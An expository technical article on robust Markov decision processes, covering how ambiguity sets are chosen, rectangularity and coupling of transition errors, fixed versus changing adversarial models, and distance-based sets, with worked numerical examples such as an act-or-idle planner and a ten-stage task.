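# Robust Markov decision processes: choosing the ambiguity set and avoiding over-cautious policies

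## The robust planning problem and its two ways of failing

A robust Markov decision process is a model for making a series of decisions when the probabilities of their outcomes are not known exactly. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the planner takes one set of transition probabilities as given and looks for the plan with the highest average reward. In the robust version, the planner considers a collection of plausible transition probabilities, called the ambiguity set (many papers say "uncertainty set"), and looks for the plan whose average reward is highest under the worst probabilities in the set for that plan.

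Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, list inventory control, transport, health care and manufacturing among the fields that use ordinary Markov decision processes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward, rests on the same theory. In all these settings someone has to supply the transition probabilities, and usually has only an estimate of them. The robust version protects against a bad estimate, but how much it protects and how much performance it gives up depend almost entirely on what the ambiguity set contains.

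### One model, estimated from data

At each step of a Markov decision process, the decision maker observes a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. It may depend on the whole history or choose actions at random, but the simplest kind, a stationary deterministic policy, assigns one fixed action to each state.

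Rewards further off count for less. A reward t steps ahead gets the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out, one can read 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the process stops and pays nothing more, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a process that lasts 20 steps on average. The value v(s) of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these weighted rewards from s onward. The highest attainable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

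v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ], with the sum running over all next states s′.

The value of a state is the reward of its best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Substituting any guess for v into the right-hand side of the equation multiplies the guess's largest error by at most γ. Repeating the substitution therefore converges to the unique solution, and choosing the maximising action in every state then gives a stationary, deterministic optimal policy.

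A planner in a working state has two actions. "Act" gives a reward of 1 per step, but with probability e it leads to a trap state with reward 0 and no exit. "Idle" gives a reward of 0.5 per step and carries no risk. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, idling forever has value 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10. The trap contributes nothing, so the value of acting forever satisfies v = 1 + γ(1 − e)v, which gives v = 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)). At e = 0, this value is 20.

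The planner does not know e. Planners usually estimate transition probabilities from past records, typically as observed frequencies, and then plan as though the estimate, called the nominal model, were true. Small errors in the estimate can cause large errors in the value. Suppose e is really 0.01 and the planner assumes 0. Facing that risk once would lower the value by 0.01 × 0.95 × 20 = 0.19. But the planner faces it at every step, and the chance of still being out of the trap falls to 82 per cent after 20 steps and 37 per cent after 100. The true value of acting is 16.8, which is 3.2 less than the planner calculates. This error is about 17 times the loss from facing the risk once. More generally, the values of a fixed policy with state-to-state probability matrix L are r + γLr + γ²L²r + ..., so an error in one entry of L affects every power of L.

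Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, put a ceiling on the damage. Their planner computes an optimal policy from estimated probabilities and then runs it in a world with different ones. For every state and action, the estimated and true distributions differ by at most k in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the planner's regret, meaning the shortfall from the best return possible in the true world, is at most

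2Rγk / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k))], which is itself at most 2Rγk / (1 − γ)².

The squared term arises because moving probability k from the worst next state to the best one misstates the future value by up to k times the largest possible value, R/(1 − γ), at each step, and these errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The factor of 2 arises because the planner can misjudge both what is attainable and what the chosen policy will deliver. With R = 1 and γ = 0.95, an error of one percentage point can lead to a regret of up to 6.4, out of a maximum return of 20. In many problems the regret is smaller. In the act-or-idle problem, a planner who assumes e = 0 when it is 0.01 has no regret, because acting is still the better choice.

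Estimation errors also lead the planner to overestimate, on average, the return of the policy it chooses. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi argue that the curse is worse in sequential problems, because the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period.

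### Planning against an adversary

The robust planner begins by choosing an ambiguity set 𝒫 of transition models. It might contain every model whose probabilities all lie within ε of the estimated ones, in which case ε is the radius of the set. Write R(π,P) for the expected discounted return of a policy π under a model P. The worst-case return of π is the lowest R(π,P) over all models in 𝒫, and the planner solves

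max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π,P).

This rule is called maximin. Grand-Clément, like many others, presents it as a zero-sum game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary, also called nature, then picks the model in which that policy does worst. The adversary is only a device for computing a lower bound on the policy's return. If the true model belongs to 𝒫, the policy's true return cannot be lower than its worst-case return. Whether a planner should care only about this bound is a separate dispute.

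As it stands the problem asks for a search over all policies and all models at once. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed when it breaks into small pieces. Give each state and action its own set 𝒫(s,a) of possible next-state distributions, and let the adversary choose from each set without regard to its choices elsewhere, a condition known as rectangularity. The worst-case values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

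v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ p·v ],

where p·v is the expected value of the next state under the distribution p. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the inner minimum.

Iyengar's proof starts with a finite number of steps. From any point onward, the adversary chooses the distributions for the present step and all later steps to minimise the planner's return. If the present choice doesn't restrict the later ones, the planner can take the minimum in two stages, first over the later distributions and then over the present one. The first stage gives the worst-case value of the next state, so the planner can work backwards from the last step, solving one small minimisation for each state and action. In discounted problems with no last step, the planner can start from any estimate of the values and repeat the calculation, because each round shrinks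 the error by a factor of γ. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also proved that the result of such games is the same whether the controller or the adversary moves first, a property they call perfect duality.

In the act-or-idle problem, let the ambiguity set hold every e from 0 up to a limit m. The trap has value 0, and the working state has value

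v = max{ 0.5 + 0.95v, min over e ≤ m of [ 1 + 0.95(1 − e)v ] }.

Since v is positive and the trap is worth nothing, the adversary always takes e = m, and v is the larger of 10 and 1/(1 − 0.95(1 − m)). With m = 0.02, acting has a worst-case return of 14.5, so the planner acts. With m = 0.06, that return drops to 9.3, so the planner idles.

### From Satia and Lave to confidence regions

Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) formulated the max-min game and its optimistic counterpart, max-max, in which nature helps the planner. They adapted policy iteration to both problems, alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it. They also studied a Bayesian planner, who holds a probability distribution over models, and used the max-min and max-max policies to bound that planner's expected return from below and above.

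In their formulation the transition probabilities had to lie in a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Iyengar later observed that the early papers did not discuss where these inequalities should come from, but White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, suggested statistical confidence limits and statements of likelihood in ordinary language as sources.

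The modern form dates from two 2005 journal papers that had circulated for some time as technical reports: Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both built ambiguity sets from statistical measures of fit, such as the likelihood of the observed data, and showed that the robust problem takes little more computation than an ordinary Markov decision process. The researchers disagreed about who had established what. In his report, Iyengar credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with the computational results but held that they had written down a robust recursion without showing that it gives the true worst-case value, which in his view requires rectangularity. Nilim and El Ghaoui referred readers to a longer report for the proofs.

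Nilim and El Ghaoui were already warning at this stage that polytopes, and above all separate intervals around each probability, can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. In a path-planning example in their journal paper, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical one, even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. This is limited evidence for the robust strategy, because it is designed to optimise the worst case, and the comparison does not establish how much time a traveller loses when the nominal model is right.

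Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) tie the ambiguity set to a stated probability. They use a record of past transitions to derive a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, where the planner chooses β in advance. They then compute the policy with the highest worst-case return over that region. Whenever the region contains the true model, the policy achieves at least that worst-case return, which gives a guarantee with confidence of at least 1 − β. That guarantee depends on the choice of β and on the quality of the region.

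### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

In this literature, the phrase "distributionally robust" refers to two different problems. Some authors use it when the adversary picks the distribution of the next state, or of an outside quantity that drives the transitions, such as customer demand in an inventory problem. This problem is a robust Markov decision process, because a transition model is just a list of next-state distributions.

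Other authors treat the transition model itself as random. Nature draws a model P from a distribution μ, the planner knows only that μ belongs to some family 𝓜, and the adversary picks μ:

max over π of min over μ in 𝓜 of the average of R(π,P) when P is drawn from μ.

Xu and Mannor (2012) work with this version in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They describe the planner's knowledge by nested sets, each with a confidence level, and these sets determine which distributions μ are admissible. Ou and Bi define the two problems separately but then call both "robust MDPs" because either can often be converted into the other.

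The difference can change the decision. Suppose the planner is certain that e is at most 0.06 and at least 90 per cent sure that it is at most 0.01. If the adversary picks the model, it chooses e = 0.06, which makes acting worth 9.3, and the planner idles. If the adversary picks the distribution, the worst it can do is put probability 0.9 on e = 0.01 and 0.1 on e = 0.06. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 16.8 + 0.1 × 9.3, or about 16.1, and the planner acts. The two problems coincide when 𝓜 contains every distribution over the ambiguity set, because the adversary can then put all the weight on the worst model. If 𝓜 contains only one distribution, the adversary has nothing to choose and the planner is an ordinary Bayesian.

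### Brittle and over-cautious policies

Acting and idling are equally good when 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)) equals c/(1 − γ), where c is the idle pay. Cross-multiplying gives 1 − γ = c(1 − γ) + cγe, and so the switching point is

e* = (1 − γ)(1 − c) / (cγ).

With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the risk threshold is 0.025/0.475, or about 0.053. The planner should act when the risk is below this threshold and idle when it is above.

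A planner who trusts a nominal model with e = 0 expects 20 from acting. If the true risk is 0.08, acting brings 7.9, while idling would have brought 10. The policy is brittle because it does well under the nominal model but badly under a slightly different true model. Much of the danger is that the plan looks good beforehand, since the planner calculates that acting is worth twice as much as idling.

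Now suppose the planner's ambiguity set runs up to e = 0.06, but the true risk is 0.005. In the worst case, acting is worth 9.3, so the planner idles and collects 10, when acting would have brought 18.3. This policy is over-cautious because it gives up nearly half of the available return to guard against a risk twelve times the real one. The planner is also paralysed, since its policy never acts. Practitioners run into over-caution with sets built by standard statistical methods. Petrik and Russel (2019) report in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that confidence regions from concentration inequalities, which are general-purpose bounds on sampling error, lead to overly conservative solutions.

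The table adds two cases in which the ambiguity set misses the true model and the planner chooses correctly anyway.

| Largest e in the set | True e | Choice | Return | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | act | 7.9 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.06 | 0.005 | idle | 10 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | act | 11.4 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | idle | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The planner makes the right decision exactly when the top of the set and the true risk fall on the same side of 0.053. Whether the set contains the true model matters for the guaranteed lower bound. In the third row, the planner chooses correctly but receives 11.4, which is less than the lower bound of 14.5 it computed. Getting a good policy and getting a reliable lower bound may therefore require different sets.

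The switching point also depends on features of the problem unrelated to the data. Changing one feature at a time, it falls to about 0.006 if idling pays 0.9 instead of 0.5, to about 0.01 if γ is 0.99 instead of 0.95 (so that the process lasts 100 steps on average), and to about 0.018 if the trap costs 1 a step instead of paying nothing. A limit on e that is harmless in one problem can therefore stop the planner from acting in another, and a radius that worked well elsewhere is a guide only if the stakes and the horizon are similar. Experience won't correct excessive caution here, because a planner who always idles never observes a transition from acting and so never gathers the data that could shrink the set.

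## Choosing which transitions may vary independently and over time

Before choosing a radius, the planner has to decide whether the ambiguity set lets the model change during a run and whether it links errors in different transition probabilities. Neither choice mattered in the act-or-idle problem, which has only one unknown probability. With several, these choices can roughly halve the guaranteed return or reduce it to zero, even if the range of each probability stays the same.

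### A fixed model or a changing one

Grand-Clément compares the two cases in a small example. The planner starts in a neutral state and chooses between two actions. Each action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. The process then returns to the neutral state, so the planner has a chance of a reward at every second step. In one possible model, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state. In the other, these outcomes are reversed.

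With γ = 0.9, a planner who knew the model would collect 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + ... = 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. A planner who doesn't know the model and uses a stationary policy does best by tossing a fair coin at every visit to the neutral state, which guarantees half as much, about 2.37. Any stationary policy that favours one action earns less under the model in which that action fails.

If the true model never changes, a planner with a memory can do much better. It tosses the coin once and learns the model from the result. If the action led to the good state, the planner keeps repeating it; otherwise it switches permanently to the other action. This policy earns half a reward on average at the first visit and a full reward at every later one, so it guarantees 0.45 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + ..., or about 4.29. No policy can guarantee more, because the first move is a guess.

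Suppose the model can change between visits. The adversary knows the planner's policy and everything that has happened so far, but not the result of the next coin toss. If the planner repeats an action because it worked last time, the adversary can predict this and make the action fail, so the learning policy guarantees only the 0.45 from its first move. Tossing the coin at every visit still guarantees 2.37. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can always make the planner's more likely action the bad one.

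The guarantee also falls to 2.37 if the model stays fixed but the set includes mixtures of the two models. Let p be the probability that the first action leads to the good state, and 1 − p the probability that the second does. The original set contains only p = 0 and p = 1. Its convex hull adds all their weighted averages, so it contains every p from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5 the two actions are identical, so the planner learns nothing useful from its observations and every policy earns 2.37. A planner can easily include these mixtures without noticing, because sets defined by a radius around an estimate are generally convex.

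| What the adversary may do | Guarantee from tossing a coin every time | Guarantee from learning from the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the two models, once | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Pick any mixture of the two, once | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Switch between the two at every visit | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| Switch after seeing the planner's action | 0 | 0 |

### Why a robust planner can be indifferent to information

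The second and third rows are typical of the sets in common use. Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy attains the highest guarantee, even among history-dependent policies, whenever the set is closed and convex and the adversary chooses separately in each state. The proof finds a stationary policy that is optimal for the model that is worst for it. Remembering history doesn't help when the model is known, so no history-dependent policy can earn more under this model than the stationary one does. A policy's worst-case return can't exceed its return under this model, so no history-dependent policy has a better guarantee.

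This result concerns only the worst-case return. Suppose the set contains every p from 0 to 1, and the true p is 0.9 and never changes. Tossing the coin every time earns 2.37. The policy that learns from its first move settles on the better action nine times out of ten and earns about 3.60. It earns more than the coin-tossing policy under every fixed p except 0.5, where the two earn the same. But both have a worst-case return of 2.37, so the maximin rule ranks them equally, and a planner who follows it has no reason to keep a record of past results.

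Under this rule, the planner won't gather information if doing so lowers its guaranteed return at all. In the act-or-idle problem with risks up to 0.06, idling forever guarantees 10, while acting once and idling afterwards guarantees 1 + 0.95 × 0.94 × 10 = 9.93. The planner therefore never acts, because trying it once would lower the guarantee by 0.07. This would hold even if one step of acting revealed the true risk, because at a risk of 0.06 the knowledge would only confirm that idling is right. At a risk of 0.005, the same knowledge would be worth about 8.

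Whether to treat the model as fixed depends on the source of the uncertainty. The failure rate of a sealed component may be unknown but nearly constant, and the planner can learn more about it with experience. Customer demand and competitors' behaviour can change during the run. A planner with time-stamped records can compare transition frequencies from early and late periods, although a stable past doesn't rule out a later change.

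In the example, a planner who wrongly assumes a changing model loses up to 1.92 of guaranteed return. A planner who wrongly assumes a fixed model expects 4.29 and may get 0.45, but only if the changes follow the planner's habits, as an intelligent opponent's would. If the two actions instead swap roles between visits with probability one half, the same learning policy still averages 2.37. Slow drift fits neither assumption well. In Grand-Clément's models of change, the transitions can jump anywhere in the set from one step to the next, whereas under slow drift recent experience remains a useful guide.

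### Which errors are linked

The planner must also decide how the adversary's choices for different states and actions depend on each other. Under Iyengar's condition, now called (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary picks the distributions for all the actions in a state together, but independently of its choices in other states. Such a set is a product of sets 𝒫(s), where each member of 𝒫(s) lists one next-state distribution for every action. In a fully coupled set, a choice in one state can restrict the choices in any other.

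The coin-tossing example is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. A single number, p, governs both actions, so when one fails the other works. Removing this link doesn't change the possible values of each action's probability of reaching the good state, but it lets the adversary make both actions fail, and the guarantee drops from 2.37 to 0.

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With an s-rectangular set, the planner may have to randomise, because the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for all actions in a state together, before the planner's action is known. Grand-Clément gives a problem with two states and two actions whose only optimal stationary policy picks one action with the irrational probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. He adds that random choices are hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

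These links between states no longer matter if the model can change over time and the adversary picks each transition after seeing the current state. If the adversary also sees the planner's action, the planner's best guarantee is the same as for a fixed model from the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the original set. If the adversary does not see the action, the planner can do no better than the best stationary policy against the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original.

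Changes in the model over time can still make a large difference to the return of a single policy when the adversary has to choose the whole model before it sees the current state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the planner has only one action and earns 1 whenever the process stays where it is. One model sends the process to the first state from anywhere, the other sends it to the second, and the ambiguity set includes all mixtures of the two. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state, the worst fixed mixture gives a return of about 4.99, out of a possible 10. An adversary that alternates between the two models can move the process at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

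### What independence between states makes possible

With an s-rectangular set, finding the worst model for a fixed stationary policy means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which an adversary's actions are the transition distributions. Its choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in others. If the set is also convex, the planner's problem satisfies a robust Bellman equation, and one stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the same results hold without convexity.

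With a coupled set, even computing the worst-case return of a single policy can be hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The points become states, the planner has only one action, and the only reward is 1 for each visit to the starting point. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the network's links, but the states are coupled because the probabilities leading into each state must also add up to 1.

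The adversary minimises the return by keeping the process away from the starting point for as long as possible. Under the condition, the average time between visits can't exceed the number of points n, so the return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reach this bound only if there is a round trip that visits every point exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast general method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also determine whether such a cycle exists. That problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for it.

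Rectangular problems are easier, but solving them exactly isn't trivial. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies sets bounded by linear inequalities and asks whether any policy guarantees at least a given return. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, a computer can check a proposed policy in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez shows that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, which is a weaker result. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether such a policy exists would also settle a long-standing open problem about parity games, which are two-player games on graphs. The difficulty comes partly from long horizons, since a standard algorithm solves the (s,a)-rectangular case in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed.

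Rectangularity is also the weakest condition that guarantees these benefits in general. Grand-Clément proves that the convex hull of the ambiguity set must be s-rectangular if the robust Bellman equation is to give the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. A closed convex set with at least two states and two actions must also be s-rectangular if every choice of rewards and discount factor is to have a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. If that policy must be deterministic as well, the convex hull has to be (s,a)-rectangular.

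The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each state, so a planner who applies it to a coupled set gets the answer for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. This answer is still a valid lower bound, since the larger set includes every model in the original, but it may be much too low.

### Ten estimates wrong at once

Consider a task with ten stages that succeeds only if every stage does. In the nominal model each stage succeeds with probability 0.9, so the task succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Each estimate may be off by up to 0.05. A rectangular set allows all ten stages to have a success rate of 0.85 at once, so the worst-case chance of completing the task is about 0.20. If at most two stages can fall to 0.85, the worst case is 0.9⁸ × 0.85², or about 0.31. A planner with a fallback worth 0.25 would refuse the task under the rectangular set and attempt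 it under the two-stage limit.

How many rates the model should allow to be low at once depends on why the estimates might be wrong. Suppose each of the ten stages independently has a 5 per cent chance of a true rate of 0.85, and otherwise has a rate of 0.9. The chance that more than two are low is about 1.2 per cent, and the chance that all ten are low is about one in ten trillion, so planning for ten low rates guards against something that practically never happens. But if one faulty sensor would lower all ten rates together, a limit of two excludes that case, and the planner would compute a lower bound of 0.31 when the true chance could be 0.20.

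Linking the errors doesn't always raise the guarantee. If all ten stages share a single unknown rate between 0.85 and 0.95, the worst case is still 0.20, because a low rate applies to every stage. But a shared rate also lets the planner pool the data from all ten stages. With ten times as many observations, the sampling error falls from 0.05 to about 0.016, and the worst case rises to 0.29.

Linking the uncertain probabilities of different stages raises the guarantee directly when a change that hurts one stage helps another. Suppose two stages succeed with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the planner lets the two probabilities vary independently, the worst chance of passing both stages is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the true worst case is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

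### Sets between independence and full coupling

Mannor, Mebel and Xu limited the number of deviations from the nominal model in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), and later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets. In an s-rectangular set, fixing the transitions in some states does not affect which transitions are possible in the others. In a k-rectangular set it can, but whichever states are fixed, their transitions can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the others. The ten-stage set with at most two deviations is 3-rectangular, because the remaining stages may contain up to two more deviations, up to one more, or none.

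The planner can add this remaining allowance to the description of the state and work backwards as usual. Let V(i,j) be the worst chance of completing the task from stage i onward when the adversary has j deviations left. At each stage the adversary compares the two options:

V(i,j) = min{ 0.9 V(i+1,j), 0.85 V(i+1,j−1) }, with the second option available only if j is at least 1.

The task now has 30 combinations of stage and allowance instead of ten stages. When the planner also makes choices, the best action may depend on the allowance, and the planner can follow such a policy only if it can tell when a deviation has happened. Ramani (2023) describes the recursion for k-rectangular sets as one for problems with a finite number of steps in *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets*.

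Factor sets, also called r-rectangular sets, link transitions through shared causes. Goyal and Grand-Clément introduced them in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, with health care, according to Ramani, as the motivation. Every next-state distribution is a weighted average of r underlying distributions, or factors:

p(s′|s,a) = u₁(s,a) w₁(s′) + ... + uᵣ(s,a) wᵣ(s′).

The planner knows the weights u, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The adversary picks each factor wᵢ from its own set 𝒲ᵢ. The same factors apply in every state, which couples the set, but Goyal and Grand-Clément show that a planner can still compute an optimal policy efficiently and that at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

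This seems to conflict with the proof that only rectangular sets have such properties. The difference lies in the rewards. That proof covers rewards that depend on the next state, while the factor model works with rewards r(s,a) that depend only on the current state and action. With these rewards, the robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ uᵢ(s,a) × (min over wᵢ in 𝒲ᵢ of wᵢ·v) ].

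The minimum for each factor is the same in every state and for every action, so an adversary would gain nothing from being able to pick different factors for different states or actions. A factor set therefore gives the same guarantee as the (s,a)-rectangular set with the same range of distributions for each state and action. Goyal and Grand-Clément present factor sets as much less conservative than earlier kinds, but under these rewards the improvement must come from narrower ranges, because the coupling alone leaves the guarantee unchanged. A planner can justify narrower ranges if it has a few factors to estimate instead of a separate distribution for every state and action.

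Sometimes the planner knows a formula for the transition probabilities but not the values of its parameters. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker give the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the planner knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂ but not the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The usual method estimates a separate interval for each position. Schnitzer and colleagues turn each interval into a constraint on θ₁ and θ₂ and keep only the pairs that satisfy all the constraints.

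Suppose the rover must communicate from three positions. The first uses only channel 1 and the second only channel 2, and each has an estimated success probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The third uses both channels equally and has an interval of 0.7 to 0.9. If the three probabilities can vary independently, the worst chance of succeeding at all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.25. But if both channels had a reliability of 0.6, the third position's success probability would also be 0.6, which is below its interval. The two reliabilities must therefore add up to at least 1.4, so the worst chance is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

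The constraints also apply to positions with no data. A position with coefficients 0.25 and 0.75 must have a success probability between 0.65 and 0.8, even if the rover has never communicated from there. With separate intervals, the planner would have to allow any probability from 0 to 1.

The resulting set is generally coupled, and finding the best policy for it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose it in larger rectangular sets that are easier to solve, with a choice between tighter sets and faster computation. Each larger set still contains the true model with at least the stated probability, so the lower bound on the return remains valid. On a range of benchmarks, they report much tighter estimates than the usual interval method gives. However, enclosing the set can lose some of this gain. If the planner computes the range for each of the three positions from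 the joint constraints and then treats the positions as independent, the worst case is 0.25 again, although the range for the position with no data remains narrow.

All of this depends on the formula being right. If it is wrong, more data will not bring the true model into the set. A wrong formula sometimes produces an empty set. For example, if the interval for the third position were 0.85 to 0.95, no pair of reliabilities below 0.8 could satisfy it. With a correct formula and intervals that have 95 per cent joint coverage across all positions, the chance of an empty set is at most 5 per cent. An empty set is therefore a reason to doubt the formula as well as the sample.

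### Are (s,a)-rectangular sets more conservative?

Researchers often describe (s,a)-rectangular sets as more conservative than s-rectangular ones. The usual reason, given by Pérez, is that s-rectangularity restricts the adversary's choices more. This is correct when the (s,a)-rectangular set contains the s-rectangular one, as in the coin-tossing example, where removing the link between the actions lowered the guarantee from 2.37 to 0. But a planner choosing between the two kinds also chooses their radii, so neither set necessarily contains the other.

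Ramani compares s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets within one family. Each set limits the distances between the adversary's distributions and the nominal ones across the actions in a state. An (s,a)-rectangular set with a common radius limits the largest of these distances, while other members of the family limit their sum or another combination from the same class of norms. For every s-rectangular set in the family, Ramani finds an (s,a)-rectangular set whose guarantee is at least as good, and vice versa. If the distance is convex and lower semicontinuous (a mild continuity condition), some (s,a)-rectangular set gives the same guarantee as the s-rectangular one.

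In a one-step problem, two actions each succeed with probability 0.8 under the nominal model, and success earns a reward of 1. If the adversary can lower each probability by 0.1, the guarantee is 0.7. If the two reductions can total at most 0.1, the planner can toss a coin between the actions and lose only 0.05 on average, for a guarantee of 0.75. If the limit on the total is 0.2, the guarantee is 0.7 again, and at 0.3 it falls to 0.65. The s-rectangular set, which limits the total, can therefore be less, equally or more conservative than the set that limits each reduction separately, depending on its radius.

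At equal radii, the s-rectangular set gives a better guarantee only because the planner can randomise. If the planner is deterministic, the adversary can apply the whole allowance of 0.1 to the one action the planner uses, so the guarantee is 0.7 under both sets. The same holds throughout Ramani's family, because all its members impose the same limit when only one action deviates. A hospital or regulator that won't accept randomised decisions therefore gains nothing from replacing an (s,a)-rectangular set with an s-rectangular one from this family at the same radius.

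Radii should also reflect the data. Contrary to the common claim, Ramani finds that the (s,a)-rectangular set is the least conservative member of the family when all the sets have to provide the same finite-sample guarantee. The one-step problem suggests why. Suppose the data show, with 95 per cent confidence, that both errors are at most 0.1. An (s,a)-rectangular set with radius 0.1 covers these cases. A set that limits the sum of the errors needs a limit of 0.2 to cover them, because both errors may be 0.1 at once. This larger set contains the first one, so the return it guarantees can't be higher.

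This argument relies on bounding each error separately. A planner who knew how the errors were distributed could set a tighter limit on their sum. If the two errors were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, 95 per cent coverage would require a radius of about 0.097 for the (s,a)-rectangular set, or a limit of about 0.168 on the sum. Neither set then contains the other. If both actions are equally good and the planner flips a coin to choose between them, the limit on the sum gives the better guarantee, 0.716 against 0.703. If only one action is good, the planner has to rely on it alone, and the (s,a)-rectangular set gives the better guarantee, 0.703 against 0.632.

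## Choosing the distance that bounds the set

Once the planner has decided which errors are linked, it must choose how far the adversary may move each next-state distribution from its estimate. Early work on distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst distribution in a set, mostly defined the set by limits on moments such as the mean and variance. But Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that very different distributions can have the same moments. These sets therefore always contain some distributions that ample data would rule out. The planner can avoid this problem by using a set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the estimate and shrinking that distance as data accumulate.

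The distance determines which distributions the adversary can choose within a given radius. Suppose an action may lead to three states, with values 0, 8 and 10. In the records, it led to the second state 20 per cent of the time, to the third 80 per cent, and never to the first. The estimated mean value of the next state is therefore 9.6. In the formulas below, q is the estimated distribution, p is the adversary's, and V(s′) is the value of the next state.

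### Moving probability to any state

The L1 distance is the sum of |p(s′) − q(s′)| over all next states, or twice the total variation. With an L1 radius of ψ the adversary can move ψ/2 of probability, because each unit counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives. It takes probability from the best next state and gives it to the worst:

worst-case mean = mean − (ψ/2) × (highest value − lowest value).

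With ψ = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.05 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, and the mean falls to 9.1.

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, derive the right-hand side as a lower bound. It is exact as long as the best state has an estimated probability of at least ψ/2. Beyond that point the adversary has emptied the best state and must take the rest from the second best, which hurts the planner less. At ψ = 1.8 the formula gives 0.6, but the true worst case is 0.8. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that is exact at every radius. With σ = ψ/2, it is

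max over α of [ mean of min(V, α) − σ(α − lowest value) ],

where α runs from the lowest value to the highest.

An L1 set lets the adversary shift probability to the lowest-value state in the whole model, even if the action has never led there and perhaps can't. If the model has a trap anywhere, the adversary can send the process there from every state with probability ψ/2, unless the planner rules those transitions out by hand. In the example, ruling out the unseen state raises the worst-case value from 9.1 to 9.5.

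### Reweighting the outcomes already seen

The chi-square distance is the sum of (p(s′) − q(s′))²/q(s′). Dividing by q makes an error of a given size more expensive for a rare outcome, and infinitely expensive for an outcome with an estimated probability of zero. For small radii σ,

worst-case mean = mean − √(σ × variance of V under q).

The variance in the example is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.64, so a radius of 0.01 gives 9.6 − 0.08 = 9.52. The adversary raises the probability of the state worth 8 from 0.20 to 0.24, but it can't move any probability to the state worth 0.

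The formula is exact as long as σ is no greater than the variance divided by (highest possible value − mean)². Above that limit, the adversary would need a negative probability. The limit is 4 in the example, but only about 0.01 for an action that yields 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Above the limit, Shi and colleagues' exact formula again caps the values at some α and picks the α that gives the highest result.

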